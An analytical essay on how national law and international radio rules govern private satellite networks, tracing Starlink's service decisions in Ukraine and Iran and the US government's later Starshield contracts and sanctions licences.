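Austria has a simpler system. The UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space's *Schematic Overview of National Regulatory Frameworks for Space Activities* (2025) describes an Austrian law, in force since December 2011, that has one ministry authorize space activities. The law also covers supervision, insurance, debris and the government's right to recover compensation it has paid for an operator's accident. A new operator needs authorization before taking over a satellite. A simple system is easier for Austria to run because it has far fewer space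 companies than the United States. The law doesn't solve the problem of customers, because like most of the national laws Grünfeld examined, it concentrates on the satellite and its operator.

### What Starlink's licences cover

The FCC does regulate Starlink. In March 2018 it authorized SpaceX to operate 4,425 satellites. It considered interference with other networks, required SpaceX to launch half of the satellites within six years, and asked for a more detailed debris plan. Two years later it licensed up to a million terminals in the United States. In April 2021 it let SpaceX move about 2,800 of the planned satellites to lower orbits, despite objections from competitors about interference and collisions. It also required SpaceX to report every six months on close approaches to other objects and on satellites it had failed to dispose of properly.

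After authorizing Starlink, the FCC supervised its satellites and their signals. The licences did not cover whether SpaceX could serve an army at war, or whether it had to consult the government before cutting one off. Sanctions and export controls did limit who could buy terminals, foreign governments could refuse to allow service on their territory, and the president had emergency powers over radio stations. But a company could comply with all of these and still decide for itself how much service to give a lawful customer in a war.

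Telephone companies don't need a permit for each subscriber, so this is arguably normal. American law treats satellite imagery differently. Under NOAA's rules, the government can order some licensed companies to limit their imaging for reasons of national security or foreign policy, a power known as shutter control. Congress could have written a similar power into the licences for satellite communications.

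The FAA can suspend a launch licence on foreign policy grounds, which gives the government some leverage over SpaceX. A long suspension would eventually weaken Starlink, because the company has to keep launching replacement satellites. But a suspension would be a slow and clumsy way to influence a decision about one customer, and it would also disrupt the government's own launches with SpaceX. SpaceX warned investors in its 2026 prospectus that providing communications in conflict zones could expose it to retaliation from foreign governments. Its space licences had not required it to discuss that risk with a regulator before it began serving Ukraine in February 2022.

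## 2022: Starlink in Ukraine, Crimea and Kherson

### Permission by tweet

SpaceX did not yet have permission to offer Starlink in Ukraine when Russia invaded on 24 February 2022. Gwynne Shotwell, the company's president, said two weeks later that it had spent about a month and a half seeking landing rights, a government's approval to serve its territory. The formal letter had still not come when Mykhailo Fedorov, a Ukrainian deputy prime minister, asked Musk on Twitter for Starlink stations on 26 February. Musk replied the same day that the service was active, and the first terminals arrived two days later. Shotwell said the tweet "was our permission", SpaceNews reported.

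The decision to provide Starlink in Ukraine is better documented than any later decision about the service there. Fedorov asked for it in public, Musk agreed in public, and Shotwell confirmed it. The US government became involved afterwards, when its aid agency, USAID, began arranging terminals for Ukraine on 1 March.

Soldiers were among the first users of Starlink in Ukraine. Russia had opened the war with a cyberattack on Viasat, the American satellite company that Ukraine's commanders relied on. Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk, quoted in Isegoria's *It was so people can watch Netflix and chill and get online* (2024), reports that Starlink soon carried calls for a special operations brigade and linked Ukraine's military to American special operations forces. A Ukrainian technology executive who helped bring in Starlink told Farrow (2023), in *Elon Musk's Shadow Rule*, that "nobody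 thought about" who controlled the network "back then."

### Who paid

By September 2022 Ukraine had about 20,000 Starlink terminals. Governments and other donors had paid all or part of the price of about 85% of them, although many people believed that Musk had donated them. Poland had contributed to almost 9,000 and the United States to almost 1,700. Marquardt reported these contributions for CNN in *Musk’s SpaceX says it can no longer pay for critical satellite services*, citing SpaceX's own figures from documents it had sent to the Pentagon.

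SpaceX could more fairly claim to have been generous with the monthly service, since it said it had funded about 70% of it. The value of that contribution depends on which price is used. SpaceX valued its best service at $4,500 a month per terminal, but most users had signed up for a $500 plan, and an ordinary customer in Ukraine paid $60. Musk put the company's total cost at $80 million by October, a figure outsiders could not check.

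USAID's part is the best documented because its inspector general investigated it. *USAID Did Not Fully Mitigate the Risk of Misuse of the Starlink* (USAID Office of Inspector General, 2025) counted 5,175 terminals: 1,508 bought by USAID and 3,667 donated by SpaceX. Recipients of the first 175 signed a promise to use them only for civilian purposes. USAID drafted a similar agreement for the other 5,000, with safeguards against misuse, but never finalized it. The Ukrainian agency that received them promised in a letter not to use them for offensive or military purposes, then passed 95% of them on to others who may not have known of any restrictions.

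SpaceX's terms also barred the USAID-bought terminals from the Donetsk and Luhansk regions in the east. Nobody put this restriction in the transfer papers, and Ukraine sent 43 terminals there between May and August. USAID did not ask how anyone was using the equipment until June 2024, after the inspection had begun. Its officials replied that tracking terminals in the first weeks of an invasion was impossible, which seems fair, and that the inspectors had found no actual misuse. They added that SpaceX had "retained sole access control, monitoring and enforcement authority". The US government had paid for terminals and shipped them to Ukraine, but it left Ukraine to supervise their use and SpaceX to control access.

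The costs grew with the fighting. In July Ukraine's top general, Valerii Zaluzhnyi, told Musk that combat was destroying about 500 terminals a month and asked for thousands more. SpaceX referred him to the Pentagon. On 8 September SpaceX wrote to the Pentagon, asking the US military to fund both the new request and the existing service, at a cost of $124 million for the rest of the year. Shotwell later told reporters that asking the Pentagon to pay was her idea, not Musk's.

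CNN published the story in mid-October, and the public reaction was hostile. Musk dropped the demand on 15 October (Barton, 2022, *Elon Musk retreats from demand for help with funding Starlink in Ukraine*). Shotwell was furious because, by her account, the Pentagon had a $145 million cheque ready to hand over. Pentagon officials kept negotiating anyway, because they wanted a written commitment in case Musk changed his mind again.

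They had some reason to worry. On 24 October, nine days after Musk promised to keep funding the service, 1,300 Ukrainian military terminals went offline over unpaid bills. Ukraine had bought them from a British company in March, according to Marquardt and Lyngaas in *Ukraine suffered a comms outage when 1,300 SpaceX satellite units went offline*. SpaceX charged $2,500 a month for each terminal, or $3.25 million a month in total. Ukraine had asked Britain to pay, but Britain decided it had higher military priorities. The army had been rotating these terminals out of use to limit the harm, but a source briefed on the outage still called it a "huge problem".

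### Crimea

In September 2022 Ukraine sent sea drones carrying explosives, steered through Starlink, against the Russian fleet at Sevastopol in occupied Crimea. Euromaidan Press' *UP* (2024), a summary of an investigation by the newspaper Ukrainska Pravda, dates the attack to the night of 16 to 17 September. The drones lost their connection about 70 kilometres from the target. One washed ashore near Sevastopol on 21 September with what looked like a Starlink terminal on top, according to Euromaidan Press' *Better than Moskva* (2022).

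The first detailed public account appeared a year later and was wrong in an important respect. In an extract from his book, published on 7 September 2023, Isaacson wrote that Musk took charge that night and secretly told his engineers to "turn off coverage within 100 kilometers of the Crimean ...". Musk replied that Starlink had never been active in the area and that he had refused Ukraine's emergency request to enable it as far as Sevastopol (Snopes, 2023). The next day Isaacson agreed that the Ukrainians had only thought they had coverage (Snopes, 2023). He then added, in a post quoted by KTVZ, that Musk "now says" the policy was older and that Musk had only reaffirmed it that night.

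The correction therefore rests largely on Musk's word. Kyrylo Budanov, then Ukraine's head of military intelligence, gave it better support because he had no obvious reason to protect Musk. In *Budanov confirmed that for some time Starlink did not work near Crimea*, Telishevska quotes him as saying that his service had also tried to use Starlink near Crimea and found no coverage. Budanov doubted that Musk had pressed a button to stop the drones.

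People who took part in the attack remember losing their connection abruptly. This is weak evidence against Musk's account, although Ukrainska Pravda presented it as a contradiction, because a boat loses its link just as abruptly when it crosses an existing coverage boundary as when somebody cuts the link. The distances are harder to reconcile with his account. If coverage ended 100 kilometres from the coast, a drone 70 kilometres from Sevastopol should already have been offline for at least 30 kilometres. One of the figures may be imprecise, or the boundary may have been somewhere else. SpaceX's records could settle this, but the company has not published them.

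Musk also gave two reasons for the missing coverage. He first cited fear of escalation, then said a few days later that US sanctions on Russian-occupied Crimea prevented SpaceX from operating there without government approval. He added that he would have obeyed an order from President Biden to turn the service on, but that none came. The reasons are compatible, since sanctions could explain why the service was off, and fear of escalation could explain why Musk didn't ask for permission to turn it on. The United States had kept Crimea under a near-total embargo since 2014. But the Treasury did not answer when Snopes asked whether the sanctions covered Starlink, and Isaacson's revised text still describes the blackout as Musk's own secret policy.

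Senior American officials knew at least part of this. Isaacson writes that Musk discussed the situation with Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, and General Mark Milley, the country's top military officer, and told them that SpaceX didn't want Starlink used for offensive purposes. He also called the Russian ambassador, who had warned him weeks earlier that an attack on Crimea could bring a nuclear response. In the passages that Isegoria reproduces, neither Sullivan nor Milley tells Musk what to do. USM's *Details of the SBU operation against the Russian fleet, which was foiled* cites a report in The Atlantic that Ukraine had planned the operation jointly with the American military. If so, an American company refused to support an attack that its own country's military had helped plan.

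The attack failed. Mazurenko (2024) reported in *First surface vessel attack on Crimea failed as Musk turned off connection* that Ukraine could not persuade Musk to provide coverage and modified the drones instead.

### What the difference between refusing and switching off changes

If SpaceX had cut the link during the attack, it would have knowingly wrecked the operation by withdrawing a service Ukraine was using. If it declined to extend coverage, the drones failed because their operators had relied on a service that did not exist there. In that case, as Fortune (2023) observed, Ukraine was the side asking to change the rules.

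The difference also affects how far Washington was involved. A company that switches off an ally's service in the middle of an attack is making its own policy. But if sanctions had closed Crimea to Starlink, the US government had set the default, and only the government could change it. Musk's refusal then looks less like private foreign policy and more like a decision not to ask for an exemption in the middle of the night for an attack the company had just heard about.

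Ukraine could not have sued for breach of a military contract in either case, because SpaceX had no such contract when it refused (Fortune, 2023). In both cases Musk decided whether the drones would have a connection, and he knew where coverage ended when the people planning the attack did not.

Three senators wrote to the defence secretary on 15 September 2023, when the Pentagon was already paying SpaceX for service in Ukraine. In their letter, published by the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2023), they acknowledged the correction but said that letting defence contractors cut off services on their own authority would still be a grave risk. They asked for a list of every time since the invasion that an American provider had restricted Ukraine's service for non-technical reasons. The public then knew little about what had happened near Kherson.

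### Kherson

In late August 2022 Ukraine launched a counteroffensive to retake the southern region of Kherson. About a month later, units advancing there and elsewhere began to lose Starlink. A Financial Times report of early October, reposted by Obshchaya Gazeta as *Ukrainian forces report Starlink outages during push against Russia*, quoted a senior Ukrainian official who called some of the outages "catastrophic". Marquardt's sources said the outages had hit without warning along the whole front line as it stood on 30 September, the day Putin declared Kherson and three other regions part of Russia.

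Roman Sinicyn, whose charity supplied terminals to the army, had an innocent explanation for the outages. He thought SpaceX was blocking Russian troops from using Starlink and had not updated its map quickly enough to keep up with the Ukrainian advance. Some units in newly liberated areas, including parts of Kherson, said their terminals worked normally.

In July 2025 Reuters reported, citing three people familiar with the order, that Musk had told Michael Nicolls, a senior Starlink engineer in California, to cut coverage in areas including Kherson and part of Donetsk. The Asian Age's *Musk shuts down Starlink service as Ukraine reclaimed territory* (2025) reprints the investigation. One of the three said Nicolls told colleagues, "We have to do this." Staff disabled at least a hundred terminals and saw the matching cells go dark on an internal map.

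At the front, drones watching Russian forces lost their feeds, and long-range artillery units struggled to aim. A Ukrainian military official and an adviser to the armed forces said this was why Ukrainian troops failed to surround a Russian position at Beryslav, a town east of the city of Kherson. Ukraine retook both places that autumn, so the shutdown did not decide the campaign. It may have let some Russian soldiers escape, though other things can also stall an encirclement.

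The three sources inferred that Musk feared Russian nuclear retaliation if Ukraine advanced further, but Reuters could not establish why he gave the order, exactly when he gave it, or how long the outage lasted. One source dated the shutdown to 30 September and the others to around then. A SpaceX spokesperson called the reporting "inaccurate" but identified no error, and Musk and Nicolls did not respond. Four months before the report, Musk had written that "Starlink will never turn off its terminals", however much he disagreed with policy on Ukraine (quoted in Zadorozhnyy, *Musk ordered Starlink shutdown during Ukraine's 2022 Kherson counteroffensive, Reuters reports*).

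The evidence for a deliberate shutdown is fairly strong. Three people described the order from the company's side, and the date they gave matches what sources at the front told journalists in 2022, long before anyone reported an order. However, all three are anonymous, and no document confirming the order has appeared. Sinicyn's theory could still explain some of the other outages.

The US government's role is much less clear. Ukrainian officials called their Pentagon contacts in a panic during the outage and got little explanation. Reuters could not determine whether anyone at the White House or the Pentagon discussed the outage with Musk afterwards. A former White House staffer said some senior officials shared Musk's fear of escalation. None of this shows that the government requested the shutdown or knew of it in advance.

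Farrow's account suggests that the Pentagon had little control over Starlink in Ukraine. In October Colin Kahl, its head of policy, phoned Musk to ask for time to arrange payment. Musk said he could see "the entire war unfolding" on a map of Starlink activity, and that it troubled him. American officials already believed that SpaceX had used geofencing to cut off the advancing troops. But they had no contract to enforce, and their priority was to stop Musk from ending the service altogether.

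### Where SpaceX drew the line

On 8 February 2023, Shotwell said publicly that SpaceX had provided Starlink for humanitarian purposes and did not mind soldiers using it to communicate, but had never meant it to be "weaponized". She was referring to reports that Ukraine used it to control attack drones. She told SpaceNews and other reporters that the standard customer agreement restricted offensive use, and that SpaceX had taken steps to enforce this, which she would not describe. She also admitted that she had not thought about the problem when the service began.

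The first argument for letting SpaceX set this limit is that it had volunteered its help. A company that gives hospitals internet access does not thereby agree to guide bombs, and Ukraine's government had no authority over an American firm. If Musk was wrong to refuse, Ukraine lost an attack that it could try again, whereas wrongly agreeing might have led to nuclear war, which he was not alone in fearing. According to Isaacson, Shotwell added that when American companies arm a foreign country, the US government normally acts as an intermediary through its Foreign Military Sales programme, a protection SpaceX did not have.

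Scott Kelly, a former astronaut who supported Ukraine, gave the main objection in an exchange with Musk that Fortune (2023) reported: "Defense from a genocidal invasion is not an offensive capability." The ships at Sevastopol were firing missiles at Ukrainian cities, and Crimea and Kherson are Ukrainian territory under international law. An army has to attack to recover its own land. A ban on offensive use therefore badly hurts the defender without affecting the invader, which has its own communications.

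Musk was also poorly placed to judge the risk. He had the Russian ambassador's warning, but not the intelligence that governments use to decide whether such a warning is a bluff. On 29 October Ukraine struck the fleet in Sevastopol with seven sea drones and nine aerial ones, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Ex-Navy captain*, and no nuclear response followed. This suggests that Musk's "mini Pearl Harbor", as he called it to Isaacson, was not a safe prediction, though one attack that ended without disaster doesn't prove that the danger was imaginary.

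Shotwell's point about institutions also counts against her own company. If governments should stand between private firms and foreign wars, then the US government should have decided where Starlink worked in a war zone. That might excuse SpaceX for refusing to provide service until it had instructions, but it is a poor excuse for cutting service that was already running.

SpaceX's denial of service is much easier to defend in Crimea than in Kherson. Steering an explosive boat into a harbour is plainly outside the uses that Shotwell accepted. The troops near Beryslav, however, lost ordinary military communications, which she had said were acceptable, along with their drone feeds and artillery data. The location limits that USAID's inspectors found in SpaceX's terms covered Donetsk and Luhansk, not Kherson. Even in Crimea, SpaceX's secrecy about where coverage ended is hard to justify. It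 could have told Ukraine's commanders without supporting any attack, and they could then have modified the drones before sending them to Sevastopol.

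## 2022 to 2026: Starlink in Iran

Protests spread across Iran in September 2022 after Mahsa Amini, a young woman, died in the custody of the morality police. On 19 September, according to USIP's *U.S. Helps Expand Internet Access for Iranians*, Musk said that SpaceX would seek an exemption from US sanctions to offer Starlink in Iran. The government cut off the internet for most of the country on 21 September. On 23 September the Treasury relaxed its rules on communications services for Iranians, and Musk announced that SpaceX was "activating Starlink". The Treasury had not quite approved the service, though a reader could easily conclude that it had from Reim's *With Nod From U.S., SpaceX To Activate Starlink In Iran*, which reported the two steps together.

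### What the Treasury permitted

US sanctions forbid American companies to sell most goods and services to Iran. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) can make exceptions through a general licence, which lets anyone do a described kind of business without applying, or a specific licence, which covers a single applicant. The document of 23 September was a general licence that replaced one from 2014, and its full text is in OFAC's *Publication of Iranian Transactions and Sanctions Regulations Web General License D-2* (2022).

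General License D-2 permits "non-commercial-grade" internet service and the sale or lease of satellite capacity for communications. Its annex adds residential consumer satellite terminals in certain export categories. A terminal counts as a consumer product only if it is on general sale to the public and the buyer can install it without much help. The licence excludes commercial-grade service, such as a dedicated satellite link with guaranteed quality. It also excludes almost anything that the exporter knows, or has reason to know, is intended for Iran's government.

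A household Starlink kit seems to fit this description fairly well. People order it online and set it up themselves, and an ordinary home subscription is not a dedicated link. But a senior Treasury official told reporters that same day that they understood Starlink's service to be "commercial grade" and its hardware to fall outside the general licence, so SpaceX would have to apply for a licence (transcribed in Iran Watch's *Briefing with Senior Administration Officials*, 2022). Reuters reported that the Treasury had said earlier that week that the 2014 licence already covered some residential satellite terminals, but had not said whether Starlink's were among them.

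By the Treasury official's account, D-2 covered neither Starlink's service nor its terminals. The official was giving an understanding of the product rather than ruling on an application, and the licence's wording left SpaceX room to disagree. SpaceX could have decided that its household kits qualified and accepted the risk that the Treasury would conclude otherwise, or it could have applied for a specific licence. The Treasury had received no application when reporters asked that week, according to Courthouse News, but it promised to give such requests priority. It does not publish specific licences, so outsiders cannot tell from its records whether SpaceX ever got one.

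Sanctions licensing makes the US government consider who the customer is, which its launch and radio licensing largely does not. D-2 treats a household in Tehran differently from an Iranian ministry. Yet D-2 is a weak form of authorization by Article VI's standard, and the Treasury did not write it with Article VI in mind. A company that relies on a general licence does not have to notify OFAC, so officials may not know about the activity and can hardly supervise it continuously.

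The Treasury's authority was also limited to American restrictions. When a reporter asked at the briefing whether the new licence conflicted with Iranian law, a State Department official replied that they were not an expert on Iranian telecommunications law.

### Smuggled terminals

Activating Starlink over Iran let terminals connect there, but hardly anyone in the country had one. Ukraine's government had welcomed its first shipment within days, whereas Iran's prohibited the service, so people had to smuggle terminals across the border. According to Iran's later complaint, they used subscriptions registered to addresses in other countries.

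In late December 2022, three months after his announcement, Musk wrote that the number of terminals active in Iran was approaching 100. By February 2026 tens of thousands of Iranians had one, according to analysts and activists cited in To Vima's *U.S. Smuggled Thousands of Starlink Terminals Into Iran After Protest Crackdown*, a Wall Street Journal report. Some of the people behind this outside estimate campaign for wider access. SpaceX could give a much more accurate figure, since it knows where each terminal connects from. More people probably get online this way than own a terminal, because neighbours can share one over Wi-Fi.

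Using a Starlink terminal is risky. The terminal needs a clear view of the sky and emits radio signals that the security services can track, according to Freedom House's *Iran's Internet Blackout and Authoritarian Playbook*. To Vima's sources said the authorities search suspects' homes and roofs for terminals. A business or family that only wanted a faster connection had little reason to take that risk, at least while the ordinary internet was working.

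### Iran's complaint

Iran took its case to the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency through which states coordinate their use of radio frequencies. The ITU's Radio Regulations, which are themselves a treaty, gave it a clearer rule to rely on than the Outer Space Treaty, which Iran has signed but not ratified. Under the Regulations, no private person or company may operate a transmitter, such as a Starlink terminal, without a licence from the government of the country concerned.

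Resolution 22, which an ITU conference adopted in 2019, applies this rule to satellite networks. A terminal may operate in a country only if that country has authorized it. The state that registered the network's frequencies with the ITU must limit service to authorized terminals "to the extent practicable". If unauthorized terminals appear, the country they are in must do what it can to stop them, and the registering state must cooperate as far as it can.

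Norway, acting for itself and the United States, was the registering state for the Starlink systems in Iran's complaint. The ITU therefore directed most of its demands to Norway, although the Outer Space Treaty points to the United States as the state responsible for SpaceX.

The twelve-member Radio Regulations Board, which hears such disputes, first considered the complaint in March 2023. ITU's *Provision of Starlink satellite services* sets out the Board's decisions at each meeting from then until March 2026. Iran first had to prove that Starlink worked on its territory, which it did by getting a terminal online and submitting the measurements. On 27 October 2023 the Board asked Norway and the United States to take immediate action to disable Starlink terminals in Iran. De Selding reported the decision in *International regulators ask US, Norway to 'immediately disable' Starlink service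 in Iran*.

SpaceX was not a party to the case, and the two governments passed its answer to the Board. They said that nobody marketed, sold or activated Starlink terminals in Iran, and that SpaceX's contracts prohibited their use there. The claim about activation is hard to reconcile with Musk's announcement, unless it meant only that SpaceX opened no accounts at Iranian addresses. The American and Norwegian regulators also suggested that the user could be Iran's own government (de Selding, *US, Norway duck issue of illicit Starlink use in Iran*). There was a little truth in this, given how Iran had gathered its evidence, but it did not explain the smuggled terminals.

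Their more serious argument was that SpaceX could not practically check every terminal's location. The company had disabled the terminals that Iran identified individually, and they saw no duty to go further. The Board was unconvinced. Users who connected from Iran received a warning in English and Persian, so the network could evidently detect their location. SpaceX had also cut off terminals by location in several other countries. In late 2025 the Board cited a case in which the company had found and disabled more than 2,500 terminals in one area. This was apparently the action near scam compounds in Myanmar that SpaceX had announced that October.

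The Board clearly had the stronger argument about what SpaceX could do, but its case on what the law required was weaker. Transmitters clearly need authorization from the country where they operate, but Resolution 22 does not explicitly require anyone to locate and switch off terminals remotely. The Board acknowledged this in 2025 and called the requirement "implied". Norway replied that it would not force SpaceX to act without an explicit rule, and the United States said the Board was misreading the resolution.

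The Board's position is also open to a moral objection that its decisions do not address. Iran wanted SpaceX to cut off people it had already cut off from the ordinary internet, partly so that they could not organize or report what its security forces were doing. The American officials who announced D-2 said that Iranians had a universal right to free expression. But Norway and the United States argued mainly about practicability and the Board's powers, rather than asking the Board to balance Iran's authority against that right, and they let the terminals keep working.

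In 2024 both governments had told the Board that their licences required SpaceX to limit its terminals to territories where it had authorization. If that is right, the American licence restricted where SpaceX could offer Starlink, though it did not deal with service to armies. SpaceX's service in Iran then appears to have breached a condition that the Federal Communications Commission was supposed to supervise. The US government did not make SpaceX comply, and another part of that government had invited SpaceX to apply for permission to serve Iranians.

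In March 2026 the Board ruled that Norway was not complying with its obligations. It also noted that the United States had by then registered other frequencies supporting Starlink in its own name, which made it directly subject to the same duties. The United States replied that the Board was exceeding its mandate. The Board urged both countries to have SpaceX disable the terminals, but concluded that it had no power to suspend Starlink's frequencies if they refused.

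Iran asked for a suspension anyway. The Board met again that summer, in a meeting that closed on 3 July. According to the ITU summary, neither Norway nor the United States had replied. The Board repeated its earlier decisions and planned to report the problem to the next world radio conference, in 2027. Apart from the terminals Iran had identified one by one, the main practical result of more than three years of proceedings was a public web page about the dispute, to which both governments had objected.

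### Blackouts and war

Iranians lost ordinary internet access again in June 2025, when Israel attacked Iran and the government responded with nationwide blackouts. Musk wrote that "the beams are on", meaning that Starlink was working over Iran. By then the US government had frozen funding for NetFreedom Pioneers, a group working to get Iranians online, and the White House was proposing to close similar programmes, KRDO reported.

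The US government became much more involved in January 2026. Large protests broke out in Iran, and on 8 January the Iranian government shut down the internet nationwide. Starlink was one of the few ways left to get online, though users reported heavy interference. KION carried reports of raids on suspected users and of military-grade jamming. Activists said SpaceX had waived its subscription fee in Iran, which mattered because sanctions make it hard for Iranians to pay a foreign company. The White House confirmed that Trump and Musk had spoken about keeping Iranians connected.

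Iran later took credit for the disruption. In October 2026 Mohammad Amin Aghamiri, the head of its National Centre for Cyberspace, described it as the country's first successful operation against Starlink terminals, according to InternetUA's Ukrainian-language report *Іран заявив про виведення з ладу терміналів Starlink під час протестів* (2026). Users' accounts from January support the claim that something was disrupting the service, but they don't show that the operation was the complete success he claimed. Iran's continued requests for Norway to switch the terminals off suggest that jamming had not solved its problem.

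After the crackdown, the US government smuggled thousands of terminals into Iran. To Vima reports that officials had argued over whether buying them would take money from other internet programmes, particularly virtual private networks (VPNs), which disguise a user's traffic to get past censorship. VPNs are cheap to distribute and can serve millions of people, but they need a working connection. Starlink works in a total shutdown, but only for people who can get to a terminal, so neither is a good substitute for the other. Freedom House notes that the administration had already ended many of the VPN programmes by cutting foreign aid.

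The case for terminals soon looked stronger. On 28 February 2026 President Trump announced "major combat operations" against Iran, and the Iranian authorities cut all internet access for 88 days. O'Neil calls this the longest nationwide blackout in modern history in *Planning for the Next Iranian Internet Blackout*. In March Iran's intelligence ministry reported seizing hundreds of Starlink systems (InternetUA, *Іран назвав конфісковані термінали Starlink "законною здобиччю"*, 2026). If the outside estimates are even roughly right, most of the terminals in the country were not seized.

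The diplomatic dispute continued after the blackout ended. On 24 September Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, held up a Starlink terminal at the UN General Assembly and praised it for giving Iranians access to information. On 4 October Iran summoned Norway's ambassador and demanded "effective and immediate" action, according to Xinhua's *Iran summons Norwegian envoy over Oslo's inaction on Starlink's "unauthorized" operations* (2026). Later that month Press TV's *Starlink* (2026) claimed that Israel had admitted smuggling terminals into Iran as well. Press TV is Iranian state media, and Iran's government benefits from presenting every terminal as a foreign weapon.

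In late November the Washington Post reported that Iranian forces had used Starlink in attacks on American troops in the region. SpaceX called the report "patently false". The newspaper stood by it, citing two people familiar with discussions inside the company. The Pentagon said it knew of no report to the defence secretary's office about the matter. Iran's foreign ministry did not confirm or deny military use. Its spokesman said that equipment Washington had sent to stir up unrest was now "lawful spoils", and that the authorities who had seized it would decide how to use it (Reuters' *Iran calls seized Starlink gear 'lawful spoils'* (2026)).

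Two anonymous sources against a flat denial is weak evidence, but the report describes something that SpaceX would find hard to prevent. A terminal connects from Iran on an account opened abroad, whether the user is a dissident or a soldier who seized it from one. Pritchard (2026), in *Iran Reportedly Used Starlink Against US Forces*, found that Starlink's customer pages list a 100 mph speed cap, limits on resellers and identity checks. The cap might stop a fast drone, but an identity check would do little about a seized terminal whose original owner had passed it.

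D-2's rules, which OFAC moved into its permanent sanctions regulations in May 2024, exclude services that the exporter knows or has reason to know are intended for Iran's government. SpaceX has more reason to suspect military use now that Iran has publicly claimed the right to use what it seizes. But disabling every terminal in the country would give Iran's government what it has been requesting at the ITU since 2023.

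### How Iran differs from Ukraine

Iran's government forbade Starlink but could not get rid of it, whereas Ukraine's government had asked for the service and its disputes with SpaceX were about getting too little of it. The US government encouraged Starlink's use in Iran from the start and eventually supplied some of the equipment. In Ukraine, by contrast, it left SpaceX to decide in 2022 where terminals worked, except possibly in Crimea because of sanctions.

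The Space Review argues that democratic governments benefit when private networks help people under repressive regimes, but that when there is a backlash, these governments often say the decisions lie with the companies. This fairly describes much of what happened in Ukraine. It fits Iran less well after January 2026, because the US government itself smuggled terminals into the country, and Iran does not need Article VI to attribute that act to the United States. SpaceX still controlled whether the smuggled terminals worked, and no public evidence shows that the US government ordered it to keep them on. The government had no need to, since Musk and the administration both wanted them on.

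This is a problem for any rule that relies on a company's home state to restrain it. Article VI requires the home state to supervise the company, but that state may approve of the conduct the foreign government is complaining about. Better monitoring would not have helped Iran, because the US government already knew Starlink was operating there and wanted it to continue.

Unlike Ukraine, Iran had its complaint examined by an international body, which named the states that had to act on it. The body applied radio law rather than Article VI. Its only explicit finding of non-compliance in March 2026 was against Norway, which does not run Starlink and did not smuggle the terminals.

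## 2023 to September 2026: Pentagon contracts, Starshield and the list of approved terminals

When Ukrainian troops lost Starlink service in 2022, the Pentagon had no Starlink contract it could enforce against SpaceX. By September 2026, the Pentagon had signed several, and Ukraine's government was deciding which terminals could work on its territory.

### The Pentagon becomes a customer

In December 2022 the Pentagon announced that an aid package for Ukraine would include satellite "terminals and services", without naming the supplier. In June 2023 it confirmed that it was buying them from SpaceX, probably through a fund for Ukraine's long-term security needs, according to Bloomberg's *Elon Musk’s SpaceX Wins Pentagon Deal for Starlink in Ukraine* (2023). The Pentagon would not tell Defense News (2023) the price, the dates or the length of the service, citing operational security.

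Bloomberg's *SpaceX Gets US Contract to Expand Ukraine’s Access to Starshield* (2024) reported that the US military's European Command had agreed to pay roughly $40 million to connect 500 terminals to Starshield. That is about $80,000 per terminal, enough for about 32 months of service at the $2,500 a month that SpaceX had charged Ukraine's army in 2022, although Starshield is more secure. A second contract, signed in August 2024, added 2,500 terminals at an undisclosed price. Together the contracts covered 3,000 terminals, a minority of the roughly 20,000 that Ukraine already had in 2022.

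In August 2025 the State Department approved a sale of up to $150 million to extend service for Ukraine's Starlink terminals. The Defense Security Cooperation Agency's notice, *Ukraine* (2025), classes it as a Foreign Military Sale, which gives SpaceX the protection that Shotwell complained in 2022 that it lacked. The notice permits a sale but is not a signed contract.

Ukraine's access to Starshield also came to depend on a contract with the US government. Denys Sienik, a senior Ukrainian diplomat, said in November 2026 that the contract would expire in mid-2027 and that Kyiv urgently wanted to negotiate a new one (The Straits Times' *Ukraine's Starshield contract with US expires next year, diplomat says* (2026)). The text is not public, so outsiders don't know whether Washington can restrict the service before the contract expires, whether it must warn Ukraine first, or what SpaceX has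 promised Washington.

### What the US government owns

SpaceX uses the name Starshield both for satellites it builds for the US government and for a secure communications service. The government owns at least some of the satellites, and Ukraine's army uses the communications service.

The Pentagon has bought dedicated Starshield satellites, according to Reuters' *What is Starshield, SpaceX’s military version of Starlink?* (2026). The satellite catalogue *SpaceX Starshield* lists four launches that each carried two classified government payloads, which its compiler assumes were Starshield satellites. Nobody has disclosed their purpose or which agency owns them. In 2025 the Space Force was also contracting with SpaceX for MILNET, a communications network that the government would own and a contractor would operate (Breaking Defense's *Space Force is contracting with SpaceX for new, secretive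 MILNET SATCOM network* (2025)).

The first contract for the Starshield communications service, worth up to $70 million, covered "end-to-end service via the Starlink constellation" for the US military, along with terminals and network management, according to Verdict. Bloomberg described Ukraine's version as an encrypted signal over Starlink that SpaceX would make available to terminals already in the country. SpaceX stated in its prospectus that "we operate Starshield".

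| Part of Ukraine's Starshield service | Who owns or controls it | What is not public |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites | SpaceX owns the Starlink satellites that form the backbone | Whether government satellites carry any of the traffic |
| Terminals | Many were Starlink terminals already in Ukraine | Who legally owns each one, and how many now have Starshield |
| Daily operation | SpaceX | Whether government staff can change settings themselves |
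| Limits on use | The US government, according to Musk | The contract terms that would confirm this |

Musk's claim that the US government owns and controls Starshield is therefore misleading about the satellites Ukraine relies on, but it could still be right about who sets the limits, because a contract can let a customer tell an operator how to run a service even if the customer owns none of the equipment. Ownership alone would not give the government full control. CSIS's *When to Use (and Not Use) “As a Service”*, a think tank's guide to buying space systems, says that a government has sole ownership and control only if its own staff also operate the system. SpaceX's engineers could still change a setting on a government-owned network, though doing so might breach a contract.

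### A threat over minerals and a bill paid by Poland

In February 2025 Reuters, citing three people familiar with the talks, reported that American negotiators had raised the possibility of cutting off Starlink while pressing Ukraine for a deal on its critical minerals. One said that during a visit by Trump's envoy Keith Kellogg, Ukraine had heard that a shutoff was imminent unless it agreed. Musk called the story false, and in March Secretary of State Marco Rubio said nobody had made such a threat. The service stayed on, and the two countries signed a minerals agreement at the end of April.

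The account is plausible, because the United States suspended military aid and intelligence sharing for about a week that March. But all three sources were anonymous, and no document has confirmed the threat. If it happened, American officials were using a private company's service as leverage in negotiations between states, and threatening to withdraw something the US government only partly paid for.

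Poland was paying for much of Ukraine's Starlink service. On 9 March 2025, Musk wrote on X that Ukraine's entire front line would collapse if he turned Starlink off. Radosław Sikorski, Poland's foreign minister, replied that Poland was paying about $50 million a year for the service and would look for other suppliers if SpaceX proved unreliable. Musk answered that Poland paid a tiny fraction of the cost and that Starlink had no substitute.

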